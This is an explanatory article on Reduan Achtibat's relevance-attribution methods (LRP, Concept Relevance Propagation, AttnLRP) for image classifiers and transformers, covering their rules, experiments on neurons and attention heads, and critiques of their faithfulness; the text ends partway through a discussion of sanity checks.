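# Reduan Achtibat on what relevance attribution reveals about model reasoning, and his critics

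## How relevance propagation works and what Achtibat added

An attribution method explains a single output of a neural network by scoring how much each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, contributed to it. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) is an attribution method that also scores the network's internal parts. It passes the output score backward through the network, using fixed rules to divide it among the parts of each layer. Each part's share is its relevance. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) developed LRP in 2015, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*.

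Reduan Achtibat, who has worked as a doctoral student at the same institute, is first author of the papers that introduced two extensions of LRP. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) follows the relevance of one internal channel at a time, and AttnLRP carries relevance through the attention layers of transformers, the architecture of today's language models. The AttnLRP team also released LXT, an open-source library that runs the method. Achtibat and his co-authors hold that relevance scores show which concepts and neurons a model uses. Whether the scores do show this depends a good deal on how the propagation rules divide them.

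### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Each layer then adds to a running list of numbers at every token position, called the residual stream.

Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value for each position, and multiplies queries by keys to get matching scores. A function called softmax turns those scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head's output at a position is the average of the values, weighted by these attention weights. A feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It contains many neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed row of weights to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron is active.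 Normalization layers between these components rescale the numbers to a standard size. At the end, the model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest logit is its top prediction for the next token.

### Dividing a score backward

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, designed LRP for image classifiers, but the procedure carries over. Run the network once and keep all the activations. Choose the output to explain, say the logit of the predicted token, and set its relevance equal to its value. Then step back one layer. Neuron $j$ received a contribution $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ (activation times weight) from each input $i$, and these contributions add up to $z_j$. The neuron's relevance $R_j$ goes back to the inputs in the same proportions:

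$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

This is the epsilon rule. An input usually feeds many neurons in the layer above, so its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them, $R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$. This step repeats for each layer until the relevance reaches the tokens or pixels.

If a neuron has inputs 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −1, the contributions are 6 and −1, so the output is 5. When a relevance of 5 arrives at this neuron, the first input receives 6 and the second −1, which again add up to 5. Relevance sums to the same total in every layer, a property called conservation, so one can read each score as a portion of the original logit.

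The small number $\varepsilon$, which takes the sign of $z_j$, limits the relevance shares when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. With contributions of 6 and −5.99 the output is 0.01, and without $\varepsilon$ a relevance of 1 would divide into 600 and −599. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 halves both shares, so half the relevance is lost. A bias, a constant that the neuron adds to its sum, also absorbs relevance. If the first neuron has a bias of 5, its output becomes 10. When a relevance of 10 arrives, the inputs still get 6 and −1, and the bias keeps the remaining 5. One can count the bias as another input, so that its share is not lost, or spread that share over the real inputs.

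A negative score means that the input counted against the output being explained, not that it was unimportant. LXT's *Quickstart* gives the example of a grammar classifier that wrongly accepts a sentence containing "they has". The word "has" gets negative relevance for the label "acceptable", so it counted toward the correct answer, but too weakly. The sign can be read this way only if the starting score is positive. GPT-2's logits are mostly negative, and the tutorial warns that GPT-2 heatmaps can have reversed signs, especially on short prompts. It suggests starting from a contrast, with 1 on the chosen logit and $-1/N$ on the others, where $N$ is the number of possible outputs.

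Bach and colleagues point out that many ways of dividing relevance satisfy conservation, including bad ones. One could divide the neuron's relevance of 5 in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions, which gives 4.29 and 0.71. These still add up to 5, but the second input, which pushed the output down, now appears to support it. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that different rules can meet, and choosing among those rules takes further argument.

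### One channel at a time

The usual way to show relevance for an image is a heatmap that colours each pixel by its score. Reduan Achtibat and Maximilian Dreyer, who contributed equally to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2023), argue with their colleagues that such a map shows "where" the relevant features are but not "what" they are. In their example, a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the heatmap picks out the head, with its black eye and red stripe. The heatmap doesn't show whether the colour, the shape or both mattered, or how much the head counted compared with the feathers, because it combines the contributions of all the network's internal features.

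CRP separates them. The networks in that paper are mostly convolutional ones, in which a channel is a grid of neurons that apply the same learned filter at every place in the image. To explain the role of one channel, run LRP from the class score back to that channel's layer, set the relevance of all the other channels there to zero, and continue backward. In the formula this is just a switch:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, \delta_{jc}\, R_j$$

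where $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to the chosen channel $c$ and 0 otherwise. The result is a heatmap for that channel alone, and its sum is the channel's contribution to the class score. If three channels in a layer hold relevances of 4, 2 and −1, their heatmaps sum to 4, 2 and −1 (setting aside what biases absorb), and laying the three maps over each other restores the ordinary heatmap. Conditions can also stack across layers, for instance the class "dog", then a channel that responds to fur, then a channel further down that feeds it. Following the relevance from one channel into the channels below it gives a graph of how the network builds a complex feature from simpler ones.

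CRP zeroes relevance during the backward pass, after the model has made its prediction, so the activations and the prediction don't change. Ablation, which is easy to confuse with this, removes part of a model by setting it to zero or to its average, then runs the model again to see what changes. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues use ablation as a separate step, to find out how much a prediction depends on the channels that CRP has singled out.

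A heatmap for channel 274 still does not show what the channel responds to. The usual way to find out is Activation Maximization, which involves sorting a set of images by how strongly each one activates the channel and guessing what the top few have in common. Achtibat and his coauthors object that a channel can be very active in an image without mattering to the prediction. A channel might reach an activation of 10 in one image but add nothing to the class score because the neurons above it are off, while in another image it reaches only 3 and the whole signal gets through. Their alternative, Relevance Maximization, sorts the images by the channel's relevance, either summed over its neurons or taken at the single highest one. Because relevance is always computed for a particular output, the same channel can have one set of example images for "dog" and a different set for another class.

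For simplicity, Achtibat and his co-authors treat each channel as encoding exactly one concept, and they chose labels such as "fur" or "red spot" by interpreting the example images themselves. They acknowledge that a concept may be spread over several channels, so they examine groups of channels in one part of the paper.

### Rules for attention

The epsilon rule covers any layer that computes a weighted sum with fixed weights. If the non-linear function after such a layer acts on each number separately, the identity rule assigns all of each output's relevance to its single input. Transformers also contain softmax, normalization, and products of two quantities that both depend on the prompt, and the epsilon rule does not properly apply to any of these.

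Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, had dealt with the problem by freezing the awkward parts. They started from a simpler attribution method, gradient times input, which multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to it. They proved that it fails to conserve relevance in attention heads when the inputs vary together with their matching scores, and that nearly all relevance disappears in normalization layers. Their fix treats the attention weights, once the model has computed them, as constants. The head's output is then an ordinary weighted sum of values,

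$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\, x_i$$

with fixed $p_{ij}$, and the usual proportional division applies. The divisor in each normalization layer gets the same treatment. In code this takes a few calls that block the gradient at the right places. This variant is CP-LRP. Its drawback is that the queries and keys receive no relevance at all. It accounts for the content that a head moved from one position to another and is silent on why the attention weights came out as they did.

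Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, set out to attribute that part too. They replace each operation with its first-order Taylor expansion, a straight-line approximation around some reference point:

$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji}\, x_i + \tilde b_j$$

Here $J_{ji}$ is the slope of output $j$ with respect to input $i$ at the reference point, and $\tilde b_j$ holds whatever is left over, including the approximation error. This looks like a linear layer with a bias, so relevance can divide as before, with $J_{ji} x_i$ in the role of the contribution:

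$$R_i = \sum_j J_{ji}\, x_i\, \frac{R_j}{f_j(x) + \varepsilon}$$

For a linear layer, any reference point gives the epsilon rule. The other operations require choosing a reference point and deciding what to do with the leftover term, and AttnLRP consists mostly of those choices.

**Softmax.** The reference point is the actual input $x$. Write $s_i$ for the softmax outputs. The slope of $s_j$ is $s_j(1 - s_j)$ with respect to its own input and $-s_j s_i$ with respect to any other input $i$. Putting these slopes into the formula and adding up gives

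$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i \Big( R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}} \Big)$$

Suppose the inputs to a softmax are 2 and 0, so the outputs are about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first input gets 2 × (1 − 0.88), or about 0.24, and the second gets zero. The remaining 0.76 goes to the bias term.

Achtibat and Hatefi's team defend this large leak. Softmax returns $1/N$ for each of its $N$ outputs even when every input is zero, so part of its output does not come from the inputs and is naturally assigned to a bias. Some earlier LRP variants gave this share back to the inputs to keep total relevance unchanged. But an input of exactly zero can then hold relevance, and the next step back divides that relevance by a number close to zero. On one LLaMa 2 prompt about Mount Everest, the two such variants the team tried produced relevances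 of up to $10^{15}$ in magnitude, while those from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

When one attention weight is close to 1, the slopes of the softmax vanish. Under the softmax rule, the bias term then absorbs all the relevance, and none reaches the queries and keys through that softmax. Relevance still flows through the attention head, because the values receive their share by a path that bypasses the softmax.

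**Products.** A head multiplies attention weights by values, $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji} V_{ip}$, and queries by keys in the same fashion. The epsilon rule first divides the relevance of $O_{jp}$ among the terms of the sum, which leaves the question of how to divide each term between its two factors. Expand a product $ab$ around its actual value and the result is $ab + ab - ab$: one $ab$ for each factor and a leftover of $-ab$. Drop the leftover, or spread it evenly, and each factor gets half. For an attention weight this comes to

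$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p A_{ji} V_{ip}\, \frac{R_{jp}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}$$

The two factors receive equal relevance, no matter how much they differ in size. When an attention weight of 0.1 is multiplied by a value of 50, each receives half of the product's relevance. They share it equally because setting either factor to zero makes the product zero. Shapley values, which come from game theory and average what each participant adds across all possible groupings, give the same split with zero as the baseline. Applying the epsilon rule to each factor separately would assign the full relevance to both, doubling the total at every product.

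**Normalization layers** divide each number in a list by a quantity $g(x)$ that depends on all of them. Expanding around the actual input is useless because the leftover term absorbs over 99% of the relevance at typical settings. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues expand around zero, where the slopes between different positions in the list vanish. Each output in the expansion then depends only on its own input, and the identity rule follows. In practice, Ali and colleagues were already doing the same thing by freezing the divisor, so Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues contributed a derivation for a heuristic that already worked.

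AttnLRP thus moves the reference point from the actual input to zero, and it keeps the leftover term in one case but removes it in the others. The second choice follows a principle, which is to keep the term where the function is non-zero at zero input, as softmax is, and remove it where the function is zero there. But a Taylor expansion alone does not yield AttnLRP, and different choices would give different scores for the same model. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) later disputed some of these rules.

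### A score for every neuron

The procedure computes relevance backward from the logit to the tokens, through everything in between, so a single backward pass also scores all the internal neurons. With a standard memory-saving technique, this takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and memory grows with the square root of the number of layers. Ablating neurons one at a time would take a forward pass for each, which means hundreds of thousands of passes in a model with that many neurons. AttnLRP also propagates relevance to queries and keys, so it can score them as well as the values inside attention heads, while CP-LRP can score only the values.

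The current version of the library simplifies this further by using a formulation from *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* (2025), by Leila Arras and colleagues, that builds the rules into the gradient computation. The user runs an ordinary backward pass and multiplies activation by gradient at any layer to get the relevance there. According to LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* page, the supported models include LLaMA, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT and GPT-2, and attributions for Qwen 3 are skewed toward the first token.

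Image transformers need one more adjustment because their gradients are noisy. The AttnLRP paper recommends the gamma rule, a version of the epsilon rule that gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the neuron's output. Users must tune the strength of that extra weight to the model and the data. When speed matters, the paper suggests skipping the softmax for standard image transformers, as CP-LRP does, because the two variants score almost the same there. For language models, *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts the full set of rules to compute the relevance of individual tokens while a model generates its answer.

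## What Achtibat and his co-authors say attribution shows

Achtibat and his co-authors often write about a model's "reasoning". In the AttnLRP paper, they say that ranking neurons by relevance picks out those "most influential for the reasoning process of the model". By "reasoning" they mean the computation that leads from an input to a single output, such as a class label or the next token, not the written chain of thought that many language models now produce before an answer. The image classifiers in the CRP paper write nothing, and relevance in a language model starts from the logit of one token. Explaining a page of written reasoning would take a separate backward pass for every token and a way of combining the results. The experiments deal with shorter outputs: a label, the next few words, or an answer of about 20 tokens.

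### Concepts in image classifiers

In the CRP paper, Achtibat and colleagues make the broad claim that the contribution of every neuron's concept in a layer "can be faithfully attributed", and that CRP gives "deep insights into the model's representation and reasoning". Their evidence consists mostly of worked examples.

One example is a photograph of a Northern Flicker, where the ordinary heatmap highlights mainly the head. To build what they call a concept atlas, Achtibat and his co-authors divide the photograph into patches of similar pixels, add up each channel's relevance within each patch, and label the patch with the highest-scoring channel. Channels they interpret as "red spot" and "black eyes" are the most relevant at the head, and two "dots" channels cover most of the upper body. Over the whole image, the dotted texture is the most relevant feature, which would be hard to guess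 from a heatmap centred on the head. The "red spot" channel is also the second most relevant in the tail, where the bird has a red stripe.

A second example breaks a concept into its components. In VGG-16, a standard image classifier, channel 102 of one late layer seems to respond to animals on branches. For a picture of a bee-eater, the channel's relevance flows mostly to lower-layer channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. This breakdown describes only that picture, and the channel may draw on other inputs for other pictures.

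Their best argument for using relevance rather than activation comes from four channels that all respond to buttons. The four activate in similar places on pictures of laptops and remote controls, but their relevance differs. For "remote control", the two channels that respond to round buttons get positive scores and the one for keyboard layouts gets a negative score. For "laptop", the signs are nearly reversed. The fourth channel gets little or no relevance for either class, but a lot for "typewriter keyboard". These scores suggest how the classifier uses its response to buttons to tell similar objects apart.

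These examples rest on relevance scores alone, but Achtibat and colleagues also ran an ablation on a picture of a safe with a watermark across it. Using CRP, they found several channels with high relevance on the watermark. The images that activated those channels most suggested white strokes in general, while the images in which the channels were most relevant showed written characters. The team then took the 20 most relevant channels active on the watermark, set them to zero one after another, and recorded the classifier's confidence. The channels had helped, but the classifier could still recognize the safe without them. The ablation was needed to show that a channel can have high relevance without being necessary for the prediction.

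Achtibat and his co-authors also searched for other classes in which one of these channels was highly relevant, and found similar watermarks on training images of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. This is a useful discovery about a widely used dataset, and anyone can check it by looking at the images. The same channel also helps the model recognize a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it to stop the model from relying on watermarks could make it worse at recognizing other classes.

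Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether people can use such explanations. They trained two classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations of predictions on bordered images and judged whether the border had influenced the model. The team recruited non-experts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned 25 people to each of five explanation methods.

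People who saw CRP heatmaps with example images recognized the border's influence 89.1% of the time when it was real, and ruled it out 72.6% of the time when it was not. Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heatmap method, was next best, with 74.9% and 52.6%. Integrated Gradients, another gradient-based method, gave 53.7% and 49.7%, about the same as guessing. Ordinary LRP also did significantly worse than CRP. Yet participants rated the CRP explanations the least clear of the five, and those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident.

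This is better evidence than the worked examples because the researchers had built the bias into the model and so knew the right answers. But participants knew which flaw to look for, which is easier than finding one nobody suspects, and Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge may have affected the results. They also write that they chose groups of 25 so that the differences in accuracy would become significant. That is ordinary planning if they fixed the number in advance, but if they chose it after looking at the results, the reported significance is too strong.

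### Neurons in a language model

For language models, Achtibat and colleagues claim that AttnLRP can "trace the most important neurons in models with billions of parameters". They illustrate this with Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, and the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which the model continues with "Arctic". They rank the neurons in the feed-forward blocks by their relevance to that word. Beyond the first three layers, most of the top neurons are in the middle of the network, and neuron 3948 in layer 17 stands out.

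They interpret this neuron in two ways. First, they collect the sentences from Wikipedia summaries that activate it most and use AttnLRP to highlight the words responsible. The sentences are about cold, such as near-freezing temperatures, harsh winters and January as the coldest month. Second, they take the fixed row of weights that the neuron adds to the residual stream and compute which vocabulary words it promotes, including "freezing", "Arctic", "skiing" and "Rudolph". The first method chooses examples by activation, which the CRP paper had criticized, but the second partly makes up for this by looking at the neuron's effect on the output.

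Using the same method on a second prompt, "Children love to eat sugar and", they find neuron 5687 in layer 18, which promotes words about candy and temptation. They then switch off the cold neuron, strongly amplify the candy neuron, and rerun a prompt about ice bears. The model now places the bears in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying neuron 4104 in layer 17, which they associate with dryness and sand, changes the answer to "desert".

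The neurons can steer the output in the direction their labels predict. It is less clear how much the original answer depended on neuron 3948. The candy neuron adds candy words to the output whenever it is active, so a strong enough boost should produce them whether or not the cold neuron had mattered. Switching off neuron 3948 alone, over many prompts, and comparing the effect with that of other neurons would test this. Two prompts and three neurons, chosen as good illustrations, can show that the method sometimes finds a meaningful neuron, but not how often.

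### Knowledge from the prompt and from memory

*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (2025), by Patrick Kahardipraja, Achtibat (who contributed equally) and colleagues, examines models that answer questions with the help of a document in the prompt. Such a model can copy the answer from the document or recall it from training. The researchers claim that relevance can "reliably categorize attention heads into in-context and parametric heads". In-context heads work with the prompt, and parametric heads supply stored knowledge. The team tested this claim on thousands of questions, using three instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters, one each from the Llama 3.1, Mistral v0.3 and Gemma 2 families.

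To tell whether a model's answer came from a supplied passage or from memory, the team used NQ-Swap, which contains 4,746 questions from Google searches. Each comes with a Wikipedia passage in which a false answer replaces the true one. In one passage, the singer Carrie Underwood replaces Louis XIV as the person who expanded the palace of Versailles. A model that gives the false answer must have taken it from the passage. In the closed-book condition, the team gave the model only the question and kept the cases it answered correctly from memory.

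For each head $h$, they add up the positive relevance of its output over all positions, which gives $R^h$. The difference score is

$$\mathcal{D}_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{open}}\left[R^h(y_{\text{cf}})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{closed}}\left[R^h(y_{\text{gold}})\right]$$

where $y_{\text{cf}}$ is the false answer from the passage, $y_{\text{gold}}$ is the true answer from memory, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions. A head that averages 0.9 with a passage and 0.2 without one scores 0.7. The 100 highest-scoring heads count as in-context and the 100 lowest as parametric, out of 1,024 heads in Llama and Mistral and 672 in Gemma. A head that contributes 0.9 in both conditions scores zero and belongs to neither group, however important it is. The score measures specialization.

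The team then ablated the heads and measured recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's response. In Llama, removing 20 heads of the type expected to matter lowered recall by between 13.86% and 63.84%, depending on the dataset and on whether the model had a document. Removing 100 lowered it by between 44.26% and 68.66%. Removing random heads made almost no difference. Removing heads selected on NQ-Swap also lowered recall on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions not used in the selection. The other two models showed similar trends.

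An existing method picks out heads by their attention weights alone. Removing 100 of those heads did roughly as much damage as removing 20 in-context heads, so relevance is clearly better at finding heads that the model needs for answering. Part of the advantage may come from the fact that the attention-based method is designed to find heads that copy from the document, while the in-context group also includes heads that process the question.

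Kahardipraja and colleagues identified that second kind of head after an unexpected result. They had assumed that each type of head matters most in one condition and very little in the other. As expected, removing parametric heads hardly affected answers based on a document. But removing in-context heads made closed-book answers, which involve no document, noticeably worse. Their explanation is that some in-context heads process the instruction, which a model needs in either case.

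They separated these heads by the relevance of their attention weights, which AttnLRP provides and CP-LRP does not. They classed heads with high relevance on the question's words as task heads, and heads with high relevance on the answer inside the document as retrieval heads. Relevance on the question peaks in the middle layers and relevance on the answer peaks in later ones, as expected if the model processes the question before it retrieves the answer.

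### Moving a head's output to another prompt

The next experiments tested these roles directly, using short biographies of 4,255 people. To test the task heads, the team ran the model on a biography followed by a question, such as where the person had studied, and saved the heads' outputs, which researchers call function vectors. They then scaled up these vectors and inserted them while the model processed someone else's biography without a question. Given only a biography of Tim Berners-Lee and the vectors from the education question, all three models answered that he had studied at The Queen's College.

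Achtibat and his co-authors saved the outputs of parametric heads as Llama processed an unfinished sentence about one person, then inserted them into a question about another. With outputs from "John Backus was born in", Llama gave Helena Bonham Carter's occupation as "computer scientist", which was Backus's. The unfinished sentence was about his birthplace, so the outputs evidently carried information about Backus in general.

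To test retrieval heads, Achtibat and his co-authors inserted a poem's title into a biography and forced the heads to attend to it. The table gives recall of the intended answer in per cent, with results for random heads in brackets.

| Intervention | Llama 3.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert task heads' outputs | 94.75 (18.00) | 88.50 (9.50) | 88.00 (7.50) |
| Insert parametric heads' outputs | 38.84 (6.68) | 44.04 (12.95) | 34.77 (6.79) |
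| Force retrieval heads to attend to the title | 93.45 (15.94) | 97.03 (8.56) | 87.36 (3.89) |

Random heads came nowhere near these results, which makes this the best evidence in the paper that the labels mean something.

The retrieval test uses an extreme setting, though. The team added 5 to the matching scores for the title and then multiplied the positive scores by 1,000. The result shows that these heads copy a phrase when they attend to it, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in normal use.

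The parametric heads did worst, and Kahardipraja and colleagues suspect that different heads hold different kinds of facts. When they tested each kind separately in Llama, the vectors from 50 heads reached a recall of 69% for occupations but only 13% for dates of birth. Using 100 heads raised recall for dates of birth to 37%.

Task heads from question answering did not work for translation, but the same selection procedure, applied to the single prompt "Translate into German: I love AI research", found 15 other heads that did. Inserting these heads' outputs made Llama translate from Spanish into French with a score of 31.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, against 33.2 when the team simply asked for a translation. Mistral scored 18.2 against 29.2, and Gemma's output was too erratic to score.

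### Tracing the source of an answer

Kahardipraja and colleagues also used the retrieval heads to detect whether an answer comes from the document or from the model's memory. They measured how strongly each retrieval head promotes a candidate word, then combined these measurements into one score with a linear probe, a weighted sum fitted to labelled examples. A high score indicates that the word comes from the document. The probe's area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen word from the document scores higher than a randomly chosen word from memory, was 95% for Llama, 98% for Mistral and 94% for Gemma.

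Weighting the heads' attention maps in the same way also locates the word in the document. The top-ranked position was correct in 97%, 96% and 84% of cases for the three models. Running AttnLRP directly from the output was more accurate, at 98%, 99% and 96%, but it needs an extra backward pass.

All these tests use passages that contradict the model's memory, because otherwise readers couldn't tell from the answer which source the model used. In practice, a document often agrees with the model's memory, and the model may use both. The probe's accuracy on conflicting answers doesn't establish how well it would measure each source's contribution when they agree.

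### Relevance as causal effect

In the Atlas paper, Kahardipraja and colleagues describe relevance in causal terms, defining an attribution method as one that gives "relevance scores indicating their causal effect on a model's output logit". They acknowledge that methods that change the input or parts of the model and measure the result are typically very faithful, but consider them too slow for large studies. They intend relevance to provide the same information faster.

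The backward pass does not change the model, so the causal evidence has to come from the ablations and insertions. These show that the selected groups of heads affect the answers, but not that a head with twice the relevance has twice the effect, or that the ranking within a group is right.

In another experiment, the team used passages with false answers and removed in-context heads to make the models fall back on memory. Llama's recall of the true answer rose from 9.5% to 35.1% with 60 heads removed, then dropped to 16.9% with 100 removed. Gemma's peaked at 27.7% with 20 removed and ended at 9.2%, below where it had started. Only Mistral's kept rising, from 12.0% to 45.9%. Kahardipraja and colleagues conclude that the influence of individual heads varies. They also note that some heads inhibit an answer, which a score built from positive relevance leaves out, and that redundant heads may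 remain undiscovered.

### Circuits and control

A circuit is a small set of connected model parts that accounts for a particular behaviour. Sayed Mohammad Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, with Achtibat as third author, extend the use of relevance to circuits in *Attribution-guided pruning for compression, circuit discovery, and targeted correction in LLMs* (2025). Claiming to have found a circuit is stronger than claiming to have found important heads, because a circuit should account for the behaviour without the rest of the model.

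Achtibat is also third author of *Attribution-Guided Decoding*, which his ML Anthology page lists under ICLR 2026. Decoding is the step in which a language model chooses its next token, so the title describes using attribution to shape an answer as well as explain it.

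## Whether relevance scores match what the model uses

An attribution is faithful if its scores match what the model uses. Nobody knows in advance which inputs a large model uses, so researchers check faithfulness indirectly. AttnLRP does very well on tests that delete words in order of relevance, but much less well on tests that compare its scores with the effect of removing single words.

### Deleting words in order of relevance

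The main evidence in the AttnLRP paper comes from perturbation curves. The test removes all the input tokens one at a time, starting with the most relevant, and records the model's output at each step. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly. A second run starts with the least relevant token, and here a good ranking keeps the output high for longer. The score is the average output of the second run minus that of the first. Suppose a three-word prompt has a logit of 8. If removing the most relevant words first gives 8, 3, 1 and 0, and removing the least relevant first gives 8, 7, 5 and 0, the averages are 3 and 5 and the score is 2. A random ranking scores about zero.

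Achtibat and colleagues deleted tokens by setting their embeddings to zero. They ran LLaMa 2 on 4,000 samples each of Wikipedia text, where it predicted the next word, and IMDB film reviews, which it classified as positive or negative. For a vision transformer, they deleted pixels from 3,200 images. On SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short documents, they instead measured how often the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer. Two of the rival methods in the table are specific to transformers. Attention rollout, in the version tested here, weights attention by gradients and then multiplies it across layers. AtMan suppresses the attention to one token at a time and measures the effect.

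| Method | ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | IMDB, LLaMa 2 | Wikipedia, LLaMa 2 | SQuAD, Mixtral | SQuAD, Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% | 3% |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% | 10% |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 | 86% | 88% |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
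| CP-LRP with gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

AttnLRP comes first or ties for first in every column, but its new attention rules explain only part of that. On images, nearly all of its lead over CP-LRP comes from the gamma rule, since applying the same rule to CP-LRP shrinks the gap from 3.66 to 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues chose the gamma settings with the same kind of perturbation test, though they did this for both methods.

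On Wikipedia, Achtibat and his colleagues replaced CP-LRP's rules with AttnLRP's one layer type at a time. Replacing the attention rules raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49, and replacing the rules for LLaMa 2's feed-forward blocks raised it further to 10.93. These blocks multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, but the team's extension of CP-LRP to them treats one as a constant. In Mixtral, which routes each token to a few of several feed-forward blocks, the largest late improvement came from the routing layer, where AttnLRP's rules raised accuracy from 78% to 96%.

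Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks of perturbation tests. A prompt with some embeddings set to zero is unlike the model's training data, so the output may fall because the input is strange rather than because an important word is missing. The result also depends on what replaces the deleted token. Taking the difference between the two deletion orders reduces both problems, since both runs contain strange inputs, but doesn't remove them. They also acknowledge that the SQuAD measure assumes the model relies only on the answer's location in the document, which is "not entirely accurate".

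These curves also depend only on the order of the scores. Doubling the highest score would not change them, so a good result does not establish that a token with a relevance of 4 supplied 4 units of the logit. The curves test only the scores for input tokens, so scores for internal parts need separate tests, such as the head ablations in the Atlas paper.

### Scrambling the weights

A heatmap can look convincing without depending on anything the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for this. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, to more than 95% accuracy on the training set, and compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.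 If a method's heatmaps stay the same, the method cannot be explaining what the trained network learned.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. On a skeletal X-ray, it gave nearly the same map for a trained network and for one with completely random weights. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had become random, but the signs of the scores changed so much that their rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost immediately.

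The main experiments did not include LRP, and the epsilon rule appears only in an appendix figure on handwritten digits. But Adebayo and colleagues note that the epsilon rule gives the same scores as gradient times input in networks that have no biases and whose only non-linear function is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The mixed result should therefore also hold for the epsilon rule in such networks.

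Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested LRP directly, focusing mainly on the z-plus rule, which divides relevance among the positive contributions only. Under this rule, relevance from different starting points becomes more alike as it passes down through the layers. Suppose each layer has two neurons, A and B. A passes 70% of its relevance to the A below and 30% to the B below, while B passes 40% to A and 60% to B. If all the relevance starts on A, three layers down 58.3% is on A and 41.7% on B. If it all starts on B, the split is 55.6% to 44.4%. After a few more layers the two heatmaps would be almost the same.

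Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such non-negative matrices converges to a matrix whose output always points in the same direction. The network's last layers, which determine the predicted class, can then change little more than the heatmap's overall scale. In tests on 200 images, the affected methods produced almost identical heatmaps for the correct class and a random one. On one photograph, the z-plus heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly indistinguishable.

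Other LRP rules fared differently:

- **Alpha-beta rules**, which weight positive contributions more heavily than negative ones, also converged in the experiments at their most common setting, although the proof does not cover them.
- **Mixtures** with the epsilon rule in the final dense layers and alpha-beta rules in the convolutional layers improved matters only partly. In VGG-16, scrambling the weights changed how strongly the heatmap highlighted each region, but not the detail within it.
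- **The epsilon rule**, with epsilon set to zero, did not converge. In ReLU networks it is equivalent to gradient times input, and it keeps negative scores.

For language models, AttnLRP uses the epsilon rule in every linear layer, and its softmax rule also produces negative scores, so the proof does not apply. Its version for image transformers is closer to the case the proof covers because it uses the gamma rule. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) notes that as gamma grows, this rule approaches the z-plus rule, which is the alpha-beta rule with no negative part.

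However, the AttnLRP paper uses small gamma values of 0.25 for convolutions and 0.05 for linear layers outside attention. For a neuron with contributions of 6 and −1 and a relevance of 5, the epsilon rule gives 6 and −1, the gamma rule at 0.05 gives 5.94 and −0.94, and the z-plus rule gives 5 and 0. The gamma rule at 0.05 therefore keeps most of the negative relevance in a single layer, but only a test could show how much class information survives many such layers.

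Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replied in defense of LRP in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They include several of LRP's developers, among them Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, who also co-authored the AttnLRP paper. They started from the observation that Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants do badly on tests that scramble a model's weights, yet clearly beat gradient methods on tests that blur the most relevant parts of an image.

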